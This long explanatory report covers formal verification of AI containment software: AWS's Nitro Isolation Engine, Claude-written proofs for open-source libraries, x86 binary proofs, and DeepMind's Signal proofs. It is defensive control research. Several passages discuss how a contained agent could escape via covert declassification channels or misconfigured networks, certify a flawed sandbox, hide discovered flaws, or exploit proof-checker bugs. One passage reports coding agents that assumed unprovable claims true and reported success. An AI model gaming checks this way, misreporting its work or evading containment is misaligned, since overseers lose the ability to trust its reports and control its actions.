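If function f turns a state described by P into one described by Q, it does the same when other memory R is present, and it leaves R unchanged. A specification of `map` therefore needs to mention only the page and the tables involved, whereas the specification of `copy` needed an explicit clause requiring all other memory to stay the same.

To prove that a function meets its specification, the team's tools work backwards through the code to compute the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code behaves as required. For example, the weakest precondition for `x + y` with unsigned 64-bit numbers is `x + y < 2^64`, so that the sum fits. The remaining step is to prove that the specification's own precondition implies the weakest precondition.

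The specifications also require every verified function to finish without a runtime error. In Rust, code that tries to use a missing value can stop the whole program, which would be serious in a component that runs beneath every virtual machine on a server.

Proving confidentiality and integrity requires a second stage. The team wrote a simpler model in which each hypercall is one indivisible step, and connected it to the detailed specifications by refinement. They proved noninterference for this model one step at a time, much as in Rushby's unwinding theorem. For integrity, they proved that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.

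When many cores make calls at once, it isn't obvious that each call can be treated as a single step. Mulligan reports that the team proved the engine's locks correct in two other tools, Iris and Verus. But when AWS released the engine, it left explaining how it reasons about the rest of the concurrent code to a later post. This part of the work could help others most, since seL4's developers don't expect to finish their own multicore proofs until 2028.

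The confidentiality theorem also allows exceptions. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), a tutorial at a programming-languages conference, describes secrecy as holding "up to permitted declassification flows". A virtual machine has to reveal some information. For instance, when it starts another of its virtual processors, the hypervisor has to know in order to schedule it. A few such exceptions do little harm to a customer who wants to protect data from other customers, but an AI agent could try to use them to send data out, as covert channels of the kind Lampson described. How much data could leave this way depends on which flows the specification permits and who can observe them.

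### What the 330,000 lines contain and who wrote them

The model and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 by June 2026. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that a large part of this is description rather than proof, covering the Graviton5 processor, the Rust code and intended behaviour of the hypercalls, and the security properties. Errors in these descriptions are more dangerous than errors in the proofs, because Isabelle rejects a bad proof but can't check whether a description of the processor is accurate. The team therefore used Isabelle to turn parts of the specification into runnable code for conformance tests, which check whether a model matches the system it describes.

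AWS compares the proof's size to seL4's. The comparison is fair for the original seL4 proof, but the seL4 proofs now exceed a million lines. Isabelle took only half an hour to check the engine's proof on an ordinary laptop when it was about a quarter of a million lines long.

AWS doesn't mention any AI-written proofs in its posts and conference abstracts. It describes people working with Isabelle's built-in automation, Sledgehammer, and proof tools they built for separation logic. It also doesn't give the number of person-years or lines of Rust, so the effort per line of code can't be compared with seL4's. Few AI laboratories could hire a team with this much expertise. Its 2026 conference abstract has 11 authors, including Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle. But laboratories could reuse some of the team's work, because the general-purpose part of the proof tools is open source (Becker,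 Chong and colleagues, 2025, *AutoCorrode software verification framework for Isabelle/HOL*).

### What the proof leaves out

In December 2025, Mulligan announced that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". A later abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gives a narrower list of what the proof covers so far. The table combines that list with AWS's descriptions of the rest of the server.

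| Part of the server | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Engine: core calls | creates, runs and removes virtual machines; manages their power state | proved |
| Engine: remaining functions | manages PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller; handles some aborts | not yet proved |
| Nitro Hypervisor | schedules virtual machines, allocates memory, moves machines between servers | outside the proof, with no direct access to customers' data |
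| Nitro Cards | storage, networking and control interfaces | outside the proof |
| Processor and Rust compiler | run and translate the engine | assumed correct |

Some of the unproved functions are exposed to attack. An abort happens when, for example, a virtual machine uses an address that isn't mapped to memory and the processor transfers control to the engine. A hostile program can cause aborts at will, so it can directly reach the code that handles them. PCI is the standard connection for network cards, storage and accelerators. These devices can access memory directly, so a mistake in assigning one could undo the isolation that the tables provide. Direct memory access was also the most awkward problem for seL4's proofs. Saidi says that AWS will extend the proofs to all the major parts of the engine that affect security.

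AWS assumes that the compiler is correct, so its theorem covers only the Rust code, whereas seL4's proofs extend to the compiled binary on at least one processor family.

AWS handles timing leaks by design instead of by proof. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' virtual machines never share the small caches closest to a processor core (L1 and L2). This prevents leaks through those caches but doesn't cover every resource that virtual machines on one server might share.

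Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, mentions earlier proofs about some of the surrounding code, specifically the firmware that runs early in start-up and one component of the Nitro Controller.

Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. In June, Saidi said that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. seL4's source code and proofs are already public. A reviewer with access to the engine's could rerun the proof in well under a day and spend most of the review checking whether the specification requires the right behavior.

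### Earlier verified hypervisors

Researchers had split a hypervisor in this way before AWS did. Mulligan cites SeKVM, a 2021 system whose developers separated a small trusted core from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and verified that core against a detailed model of multicore Arm hardware. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) verified VeriSMo, a security module written in Rust for virtual machines whose security doesn't depend on trusting the hypervisor. AWS's main advance over such projects is running its verified component in a commercial cloud.

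### What a laboratory could use

The engine shows that redesigning software can make verification practical when proving the existing version correct would be infeasible. A laboratory could do the same with other parts of its containment system. For example, a small verified program could hold all of an agent's passwords and check each request to use one, while the much larger agent software stayed unverified. This approach requires rewriting working software so that every request passes through the small component.

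This approach leaves unverified code to determine what is allowed. If management software connects an agent's virtual machine to the wrong network, the agent can use that network even though the engine still isolates the machine's memory. For containment, such mistakes may matter more than flaws in the hypervisor, because an agent can exploit them without defeating any security mechanism.

Still, a laboratory could benefit from the engine today. The model's arithmetic runs on accelerators, but an agent's commands mostly need ordinary processors. A laboratory could run those commands on Graviton5 machines, with a separate virtual machine for each agent. Agents in containers on one virtual machine would share its kernel, and the engine would not isolate them from each other. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. InfoQ reports that the database company ClickHouse saw a 36% performance gain over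 the previous generation without changing its code. But the processor is also new, so that figure doesn't measure the engine's own effect on speed.

Monitoring is harder, because AWS built the system to keep everyone, including its own staff, out of a customer's virtual machine. Wilson (2026) states in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that no person or system has any way to read the virtual machine's memory from outside. This protects secrets well, but it also prevents a laboratory from inspecting a suspicious agent's memory from the host. The laboratory has to either put the monitor inside the virtual machine, where the agent might tamper with it, or watch the traffic going in and out. Watching the traffic seems safer, but it reveals less about what the agent is doing.

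The engine offers less protection for the model itself. Wilson's slides say that AWS enforces confidentiality on AI accelerators "by design", but that is a claim about architecture, while the published proof covers the engine on Graviton5. A server that runs a large model also needs accelerator drivers and firmware, and it depends on the device management that AWS has yet to verify. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* describes an open-source hypervisor that addresses part of this problem by restricting the memory that devices can access on AMD machines. NOVA has a formal specification and proofs but is still experimental.

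## Anthropic and Theorem: machine-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Amazon's engineers rewrote their isolation code so that they could verify it. Most of the software around an AI agent will never be rewritten for verification, and much of it is open-source libraries that read files, unpack compressed data or interpret messages. For example, an agent's request to use a tool often arrives as JSON, a text format for structured data, and a program outside the sandbox has to read it. If that program has a memory error, a malformed request could give the agent control of the program.

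In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq, over 500 times the length of the proof for Amazon's engine. But it proved only that certain programs built on these libraries don't crash on any input under 64 MB, which is a far weaker property than isolation.

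### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. To fuzz a library, developers write a short program, called an entry point here, that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. The fuzzer runs this program on one string after another and reports any that crash the program.

An entry point already contains most of a specification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically. If `run(P, x)` is what happens when program P receives the bytes x, each theorem has roughly this form:

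`length(x) < 64 MB ⟹ run(P, x) exits normally` for every string of bytes x

A program exits normally if it finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A fuzzer checks for a normal exit only on the strings it tries.

Claude proved theorems for 239 entry points, about two per library. Each theorem covers a whole program, so Claude had to prove that the calls inside the program were safe too. The theorem about the `copy` routine, by contrast, guaranteed nothing if unverified code called the routine with too small a buffer. The only condition on the input is a maximum length, which an operator can enforce by rejecting anything longer.

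The theorem depends on what the developers chose to test. It doesn't apply if an application calls the library's functions in a different order from the fuzz test, or calls functions that the test leaves out.

Assertions can make the theorem stronger. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. Suppose a fuzz test compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original. Proving that the assertion never fails then proves that compression loses no data. Without assertions, the theorem covers only crashes and memory errors.

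### How a failed proof exposes a bug

cJSON, a C library for reading JSON, is a convenient example. A JSON list can contain other lists, and the library calls itself again for each inner list. Every unfinished call takes up part of the stack, an area of memory that is usually limited to 8 MB on Linux. If each call used only 16 bytes, the stack would have room for about 500,000 levels of nesting. A 64 MB file can contain more than 60 million opening brackets. cJSON survives such a file because it refuses to go beyond a fixed depth.

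A proof that the stack never runs out has to show that this check works, using an invariant such as `depth ≤ limit`. The invariant holds at the start, when the depth is zero, and still holds at each inner call because the program checks the depth first. The most stack space the program can use is then the limit multiplied by the space per call.

Claude's work on an entry point follows a loop:

1. It states the theorem that the fuzz test implies.
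2. It attempts the proof, looking for an invariant for each loop and each function that calls itself.
3. If it can't prove some step, it looks for a bug that would explain the failure.
4. If it finds one, it patches the code and continues the proof with the patched version.

If cJSON had no depth check, Claude would be unable to prove `depth ≤ limit`, because nothing in the program would guarantee it. A failed step doesn't always mean there is a bug, though, since the invariant may be too weak or the prover may have missed an argument. With a fuzz test, anyone can easily check by running the original program on the suspicious input and seeing whether it crashes.

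OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

The patches may be the most useful result for now, because they help everyone who installs them, whatever processor they use. The theorems hold only for the patched programs, so an operator running an older release has neither the fix nor the guarantee.

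Others have found bugs this way too. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, began modelling a rule about account balances in Rocq before anyone had implemented it, and found the first bug within a few weeks. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code asked a Claude model to formalise one of the company's own software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes.

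Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. A model that writes its own description of a program can prove things that are true only of the description. Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of this problem by proving theorems about the compiled program itself. They still needed descriptions of the processor and of Linux, but all 239 theorems can share these, which makes it practical for people to examine them carefully. However, a mistake in a shared description could undermine every theorem.

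### 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C

Claude's proof for cJSON has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. That is about 70 times the ratio for seL4's original proof, which had 23 lines per line of code and established a much stronger property.

Much of the difference comes from working on compiled code. OpenNET gives a typical figure of 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. cJSON's proof is about that long, so its compiled program probably has about 18,000 instructions too. A line of C usually compiles to a handful of instructions, so 391 lines would account for only a few thousand of them. Most of the rest are probably from the C library, a set of standard routines for jobs such as allocating memory, which the compiler's tools copy into the program.

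Unlike Amazon's proof, proofs at this level don't rely on the compiler being correct. They don't depend on the programming language either, so the method can also cover hand-written assembly.

Length matters less when a machine writes the proof and another program checks it. seL4's team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. Because proofs took people so long to write, they kept their proofs short and their programs small, which may no longer be necessary. The 18,000 person-years are not a measure of labour saved, since no team would ever have attempted this by hand.

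Long proofs still take a lot of work to maintain when the code changes. A compiler update can alter instructions throughout a program even if the source code stays the same, and a proof about the old instructions doesn't apply to the new ones. Popular libraries also release new versions regularly, and somebody has to repair the proofs each time to keep the guarantee.

### What machine-written proofs cost

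Anthropic and Theorem's main expense in producing proofs is tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The cost per proof fell during the project because newer models worked more efficiently and Claude could reuse earlier proofs.

Reuse can save much of the work because so many of the programs contain the same C library. Suppose three-quarters of every program were shared code, and the effort needed for a proof were proportional to the program's length. If proving one program from scratch takes one unit of effort, proving all 239 separately takes 239 units. Proving the shared part once and then each program's own part takes 0.75 + 239 × 0.25, or about 60 units. Real savings depend on how general the shared proofs are. For example, a theorem about memory allocation that holds only for small requests may not help with the next library.

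Expert labour is still expensive. By Kleppmann's wild guess, a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's. As recently as July 2025, one Rocq proof took Category Labs four person-weeks. Projects like Anthropic and Theorem's still need such experts, who now spend their time describing the processor, choosing the theorem and making the proofs reusable. The libraries share this preparation, so the work per library falls as the number of libraries grows. A laboratory that wanted to verify a single unusual program would have to do the preparation itself or reuse somebody else's.

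### Correct output as well as no crashes

A version of cJSON that returned an empty list for every input would satisfy its theorem, like the memory-safe `copy` that filled its destination with zeros. A filter that read an agent's requests without crashing and then approved the wrong ones would satisfy the same kind of theorem.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) is about flaws of this kind. A logic bug occurs when software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

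A proof can rule out logic bugs if somebody has written down what the code should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the format's long-standing public standard. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models implemented entirely in assembly code. It has Lean proofs that, on six families of processors, each routine computes what its algorithm's long-established specification requires.

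Python has no complete formal standard, so the project's Python interpreter was a harder test. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the language. It then used the verification tool Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof can't show that the description is right, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters, OpenNET reports. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves about 850 disagreements, all known edge cases.

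This is a sensible way to check a specification that nobody can prove correct. If the interpreter provably follows the specification but behaves differently from CPython, the specification must be wrong somewhere. But the method requires a program that people already trust, and nobody has one that gives the right answer to every question about what an AI agent should be allowed to do.

### A computer few servers resemble

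The theorems are about programs for RISC-V, a simple, open processor instruction set that few servers use. Each program is single-threaded, so it does one thing at a time, and statically linked, so it contains a fixed copy of every library it needs. Its C library is musl, a small implementation with simple code. The proofs represent Linux only by a formal description of how it responds to a program's requests, so they don't cover bugs in the real kernel or hardware faults.

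Most people run these libraries under different conditions, on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a larger C library that is loaded when the program starts. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this. For someone with an x86 server, the theorem about cJSON is good evidence that the C code has no memory errors, since most such errors would appear on any processor. But it isn't a proof, because the x86 program comes from a different compiler and uses a different C library.

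The 64 MB limit also excludes some real bugs. Programs often store lengths in 32-bit numbers, which overflow at about 4.3 billion. A program that reserves 8 bytes of memory for each byte of input would reach that point with a 512 MB input. A theorem that covers only smaller inputs can be true even if the program fails at 512 MB.

### Zellic and V12 on x86

Eight days later, another team published a proof for the more common processor. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a collaboration between the security company Zellic and V12 that began in mid-September. It combines leading AI models with guidance from human experts. Leip believes this is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc.

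x86 has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. Before a simple C program even reaches its own code, glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. It also chooses among several versions of common routines to suit the processor. One such routine compares two pieces of text. The version that glibc chose on the team's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The team had to reason about the longer version because glibc calls it during start-up.

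The proof covers a program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Every run that reaches the program's own code must end in a specified way. A run may get stuck or crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what the program can do before then, such as what it can print.

The theorem also has a number of assumptions:

- the processor is the same model as the one in the team's development machine;
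- the small block of code that Linux adds to each process is the version from the test system, or is absent;
- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory;
- nothing outside the process interferes with it;
- nobody has changed glibc's optional settings.

The assumption about the processor is restrictive because glibc may choose different routines on another model of x86 processor, and nobody has proved anything about those. A cloud operator with several generations of servers would need either a proof for each generation or a way to make glibc choose the same routines on all of them. The assumption about memory could fail if a hostile program on the same machine used up most of it.

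Zellic and V12's proof, like Anthropic and Theorem's, is limited to single-threaded, statically linked programs. Zellic and V12 call their release a research preview, and it contains proofs about a few binaries, compared with Anthropic and Theorem's 239 entry points. But Zellic and V12 started only about six weeks before publication, so the restriction to RISC-V probably won't last long.

| Project | Code | Processor | What the proofs establish |
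|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | RISC-V | no crashes on inputs under 64 MB |
| Zellic and V12 | a few programs that use glibc | one model of x86 | each program's specified behaviour, once start-up succeeds |
| Verified Garbage | cryptographic routines | six families, including x86-64 and 64-bit Arm | correct results, no undefined behaviour and constant timing |

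### From a library to a kernel

Size may not be the main obstacle to verifying a kernel or hypervisor, though both are much larger than cJSON. A compiled Linux kernel without its optional modules has perhaps five million instructions. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, it would need about 165 million lines, slightly fewer than Claude has already written for the libraries. A kernel would almost certainly need more lines per instruction, because kernels do several things that these libraries don't.

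Concurrency is probably the hardest of them. In the simplified version of Amazon's engine in the previous section, the call `map(A, g, p)` gives page p to virtual machine A if the page is free. Suppose two processor cores handle calls for different virtual machines at once. Both check p while it is still free, and both then add it to a table, so two virtual machines can now read the same memory. Each call would have been correct on its own. Two routines of 100 steps each can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 ways, too many to check one by one. The proof has to show that a lock, or some other rule, makes the dangerous orders impossible.

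Interrupts cause similar trouble even on one core. When a network card sends an interrupt, the processor may stop what it is doing and run other code. The kernel hides this from ordinary programs by restoring their state afterwards, but kernel code has no such protection, so an interrupt may change data it was using.

A proof about cJSON can assume that a byte in the program's memory changes only when the program writes to it. It doesn't have to account for direct memory access by devices, which complicates both seL4's and Amazon's proofs.

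A kernel also runs much longer than a fuzz test, which starts with fresh memory, reads one input and exits. Because a kernel runs for months and serves many programs, every call starts from the state left by earlier calls. A theorem about a kernel therefore has to hold for any sequence of calls from any mixture of programs, including hostile ones. seL4's developers handled this with invariants such as `valid_objs`, and finding the right ones took much of their effort. Claude also had to find invariants for the libraries, but most of those concern a single loop or function.

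Human experts have solved all of these problems for small systems, but we can't yet tell from the work on libraries how well AI can solve them for large ones. A good intermediate test would be to have AI verify the functions of Amazon's engine that AWS hasn't yet verified, such as device management, because the code is small and people have already built the framework for the proof.

### Two forecasts

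In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. The argument was mostly economic. For most software, proofs had cost more than the bugs they would prevent, and developers had little reason to pay for them because users bore much of the damage. If AI wrote the proofs, verification would become worthwhile for far more programs. Kleppmann expected full automation "in the next few years" and thought programmers' habits would soon be a bigger obstacle than the technology.

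Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, made a similar prediction that same month and considered it fulfilled by November 2026. Keles observes that people used to ask how to prove a given property and now ask what they still can't prove. AI has also made each bug more expensive by making attacks more likely. But hearing that a system is "formally verified" still doesn't give Keles much confidence, because people use the phrase for very different things.

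Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific forecast in June 2026, four months before Anthropic and Theorem published their results. He gave a probability of over 80% that there will be a proof by the end of 2027 that Linux has no memory errors.

The libraries make this forecast look more plausible than it did in June. They show that AI can verify existing C code without a redesign and can produce proofs of roughly the necessary length. Memory safety is also a convenient goal because its definition is short and nearly the same for every program, so people don't have to write a specification for each of the kernel's thousands of functions. However, the library proofs leave out concurrency, interrupts and devices. The forecast's plausibility also depends on what counts as Linux. A proof for one configuration with a handful of device drivers seems quite possible by the end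 of 2027, but 80% seems high for a proof that covers every driver on every supported processor.

Even the smaller result would help containment by closing off one way for an agent to escape from a container. It would not prevent mistakes in setting which files and passwords an agent can reach.

Ruling out mistakes of that sort requires specifying who may do what, and such specifications are long. Irving's own caveat is about specifications written by AI. A person can read the definition of memory safety in an afternoon, but might not notice one missing condition in thousands of lines about permissions, and the proof checker wouldn't detect it either. Kleppmann also expected AI to help write specifications and thought the risk of losing subtleties in translation was manageable. That may be true for ordinary software, where mistakes are usually accidents, but it is much less reassuring if the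 model writing the specification is the one the software has to contain. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) has a human guide the agent that writes specifications, and accepts a proof only if it matches the approved version.

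## Google DeepMind's proofs for Signal: checking proofs written by an untrusted AI

A laboratory that wants to verify its containment software will probably have an AI model write the proofs, because so few people can. The model best at writing proofs may be the one the software has to contain. If that model were trying to escape, it would have a reason to certify a flawed sandbox, so the laboratory needs a way to use the proofs without trusting the model.

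Google DeepMind released AlphaProof Code in November 2026. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it to produce proofs about libsignal, Signal's implementation of the protocol that encrypts its messages. Variants of the protocol also protect WhatsApp and Google Messages. Signal isn't used to contain AI models, but a laboratory could produce proofs about a sandbox in the same way.

### People approve the specification and agents write the proofs

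The researchers guided an agent that turned Signal's security goals into Lean specifications. Two models from rival companies, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, helped with this, according to Antipov's *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (2026). People reviewed every specification, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). A team of Gemini agents then searched for proofs on its own. A gatekeeping step rejected any change to what the agents had to prove, and Lean's proof checker tested whether each proof was valid.

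Gatekeeping matters even when nobody suspects agents of trying to escape, because they also take shortcuts. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. When an agent couldn't prove a claim, it told the tool to assume the claim was true and reported success.

Human review alone would not stop an agent that keeps trying. If a reviewer catches 99% of improper changes to a specification, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A program that compares each submission with the approved text applies the same check to every attempt.

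*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. People give its system, CryptoProver, a specification for each of a library's public functions and a fixed set of trusted facts. For a cryptographic library that Signal uses, the system wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's original developers had spent five months on their own proof with three people. The 11.4 hours exclude the human work of preparing the public specifications and trusted facts, which a laboratory could not hand to an untrusted model.

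### What the proofs establish about Signal

Five people ran the Signal project for four weeks. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the project's announcement, gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs cover about 140,000 machine instructions, at about 46 lines per instruction, somewhat more than in Anthropic and Theorem's library proofs. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof. These trusted lines contain the specifications and a description of the processor.

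The verified program is a small command-line tool that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. Its proofs, like those for the library, are about the compiled program.

A conversation begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two people's devices agree on a shared secret. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the encryption keys. In a much simplified ratchet, the program computes each new key from the previous one and deletes the old one:

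`k(i+1) = H(k(i))`

The function H is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Somebody who steals k(5) therefore can't work out k(4), and earlier messages stay secret. This property is called forward secrecy. The thief can still compute k(6) and every later key, so from time to time the two devices also mix in a new secret r:

`k(i+1) = H(k(i), r)`

A thief who no longer has access to either device doesn't know r, so they can't work out any later keys. This recovery is called post-compromise security. The researchers also proved secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which means that messages come from the person they appear to come from.

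A program can lose these properties while appearing to work. If it failed to delete k(4), every message would still arrive and decrypt correctly, but forward secrecy would be gone. Ordinary tests of the program's output would not reveal this, and neither would a proof about the protocol's design. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol.

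The ten theorems have two kinds of proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so that only the right key can decrypt a message. Computational proofs assume the attacker can do any feasible calculation, and they put an upper limit on the chance of success. For example, an attacker guessing which of two messages was sent should be right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is tiny if the cryptographic building blocks are sound. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover only attackers with classical computers. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret against a future attacker with a quantum computer.

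The proofs don't cover group chats, multi-device use, side channels or key generation. Leaving out key generation is a serious omission, because even the best ratchet is useless if an attacker can guess the first key. Debian, a version of Linux, once shipped a faulty change to a cryptographic library that made keys guessable.

### Two old bugs put back

The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined, according to a WIRED report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). One would hope for this result from well-studied code, but a specification that was too weak would have produced the same result.

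To test for this, the researchers put two old bugs back into copies of the program. One made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke its check of a public key when two people reconnected. The agents proved that each copy violates one of the symbolic theorems. A failure to verify the copies would have been weak evidence, because the agents might have missed a proof that existed.

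The specifications are therefore strong enough to exclude at least these two bugs. The researchers chose both bugs and knew about them in advance, so the test can't show how many other bugs the specifications would allow. A laboratory could run a harder version of the test on its own sandbox by having people who hadn't seen the specification put hundreds of faults into copies of the code.

### Why a false proof should fail

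A proof in Lean consists of steps, each of which applies a rule to facts already established. Suppose a proof has to show that a memory address a is below a limit c. It might use the rule that a < b and b < c imply a < c. The checker confirms that the proof has established both facts and that they fit the rule. If an agent has established b < a instead of a < b, the rule doesn't apply and the checker rejects the whole proof.

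With a correct checker and a sound specification, a hostile model can't get a false theorem accepted, but it can still withhold information. A model that tries to verify a sandbox studies the code closely and is likely to notice flaws. If it finds one, it can't prove that the code is safe, but it can say that the proof is difficult and not report the flaw. Laboratories should therefore treat an unfinished proof as a sign of a possible flaw and give the problem to a different model.

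The agents on the Signal project also flagged roughly 1% of the material for people to examine more closely. This saves time if the agents are honest, but people can't rely on an untrusted model's choice of what to show them, so they would have to read all the trusted lines.

### Where trust remains

The specification may omit something important. An omission is less worrying for Signal than for a sandbox written by a hostile model, because Signal's programmers were trying to write secure code. A hostile model could put a flaw where the specification imposes no requirement and still write a valid proof. Letting an untrusted model write proofs about other people's code is therefore much safer than letting it write both the code and the proofs.

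The processor description may also be wrong. As with Amazon's engine, the proof checker can't detect this, so researchers have to test the description against a real chip.

Whether the proofs apply also depends on the build process, which turns source code into the program people run. They cover one program, built with version 0.105.4 of libsignal for 64-bit Arm Linux. The Signal app on a phone is a different build, and according to VPNLab.io, the researchers expect their results to carry over only if the app runs the protocol code unchanged. A laboratory would have to confirm that its servers run exactly the verified file, and keep the contained model away from the systems that build and install that file.

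Trusting these proofs also requires trusting the proof checker. Lean's checker had two serious flaws in July 2026, either of which could have let a maliciously written file pass as a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The second came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The developers fixed it within an hour of a report, according to skybrian's excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

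The fast fix is reassuring, but the help from AI is less so, because a model that can find flaws in a proof checker for its developers could also find them for its own use. Flaws in other parts of Lean matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made a nonsensical proof appear to have passed. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

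### Checking a proof again with other tools

Lean's developers provide several levels of checking for people who don't trust a proof's author. One tool, lean4checker, reruns Lean's checker on a finished proof. It catches many bugs and some cheating, but Lean's manual warns that the result is meaningful only if whoever wrote the imported libraries is not "very cunningly malicious". A laboratory can't assume that about a model it is trying to contain.

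For dishonest authors, the developers recommend a stricter tool called comparator. It works roughly as follows:

1. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank.
2. The untrusted author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it.
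4. It confirms that the theorem and all the definitions it uses are the same in both files, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.
5. The proof checker then goes through the proof, and a second, independent checker called nanoda can repeat the work.

The fourth step is a form of gatekeeping. The third step requires a laboratory to have a working sandbox in order to check a proof about its sandbox. This is only partly circular, because checking a proof requires no internet connection or passwords. The laboratory can check it on an isolated computer and erase the machine afterwards, which it can't do with the servers its agents work on.

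Lean's instructions list comparator's assumptions, including that the user controls the challenge file and everything it imports, that the sandbox is secure, and that the proof checker is correct. The first of the July flaws didn't affect comparator, but the second did. Nanoda had a different flaw, and Kumar showed that a single file could get past both programs, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Developers have since fixed both.

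Two checkers are still much better than one. If a model had a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1% chance of getting past both. More checkers would reduce this further. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, which takes 20 to 50% longer than Lean's original checker and can check all of Lean's main mathematics library. Carneiro also proved parts of the checker correct.

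Anyone who keeps the file of a false proof that passes today can also run it through next year's checkers, which will have fewer known flaws and may catch it. A model that gets a false proof past today's checker therefore leaves behind evidence of what it did, though this helps only if the model hasn't escaped in the meantime.

Outsiders can recheck the Signal proofs because the researchers published them, though doing so may need a large computer. Anthropic had the mathematician who writes the blog Xena check its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is twice as long as the Signal proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an ordinary machine ran out of memory, but the check succeeded on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

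### Can people review what the proofs rest on?

Keles argues that rechecking proofs addresses the easy part of the problem. People don't need to review the proofs, but they do need to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the provers, which is hard. A bug report, by contrast, is easy to confirm by reproducing the bug.

In the past, readers could rely on the reputation of the people behind a project such as seL4. Other researchers reviewed the work and built on it, but according to Keles these systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of software tenfold and that of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people who can review a formal definition has not grown as fast. Proofs about compiled programs shrink the trusted base, but Keles considers what is left "still huge".

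People could read the 26,000 trusted lines, though not the 6.5 million lines of proofs. At 100 lines an hour, a slow pace that leaves time to think, one person would need 260 hours for the trusted lines and more than 30 years of full-time work for the proofs. At 40 hours a week, the five-person Signal team had 800 hours over four weeks, so one careful reading of the trusted lines would have taken about a third of its time. The next project on the same kind of processor could also reuse the processor description.

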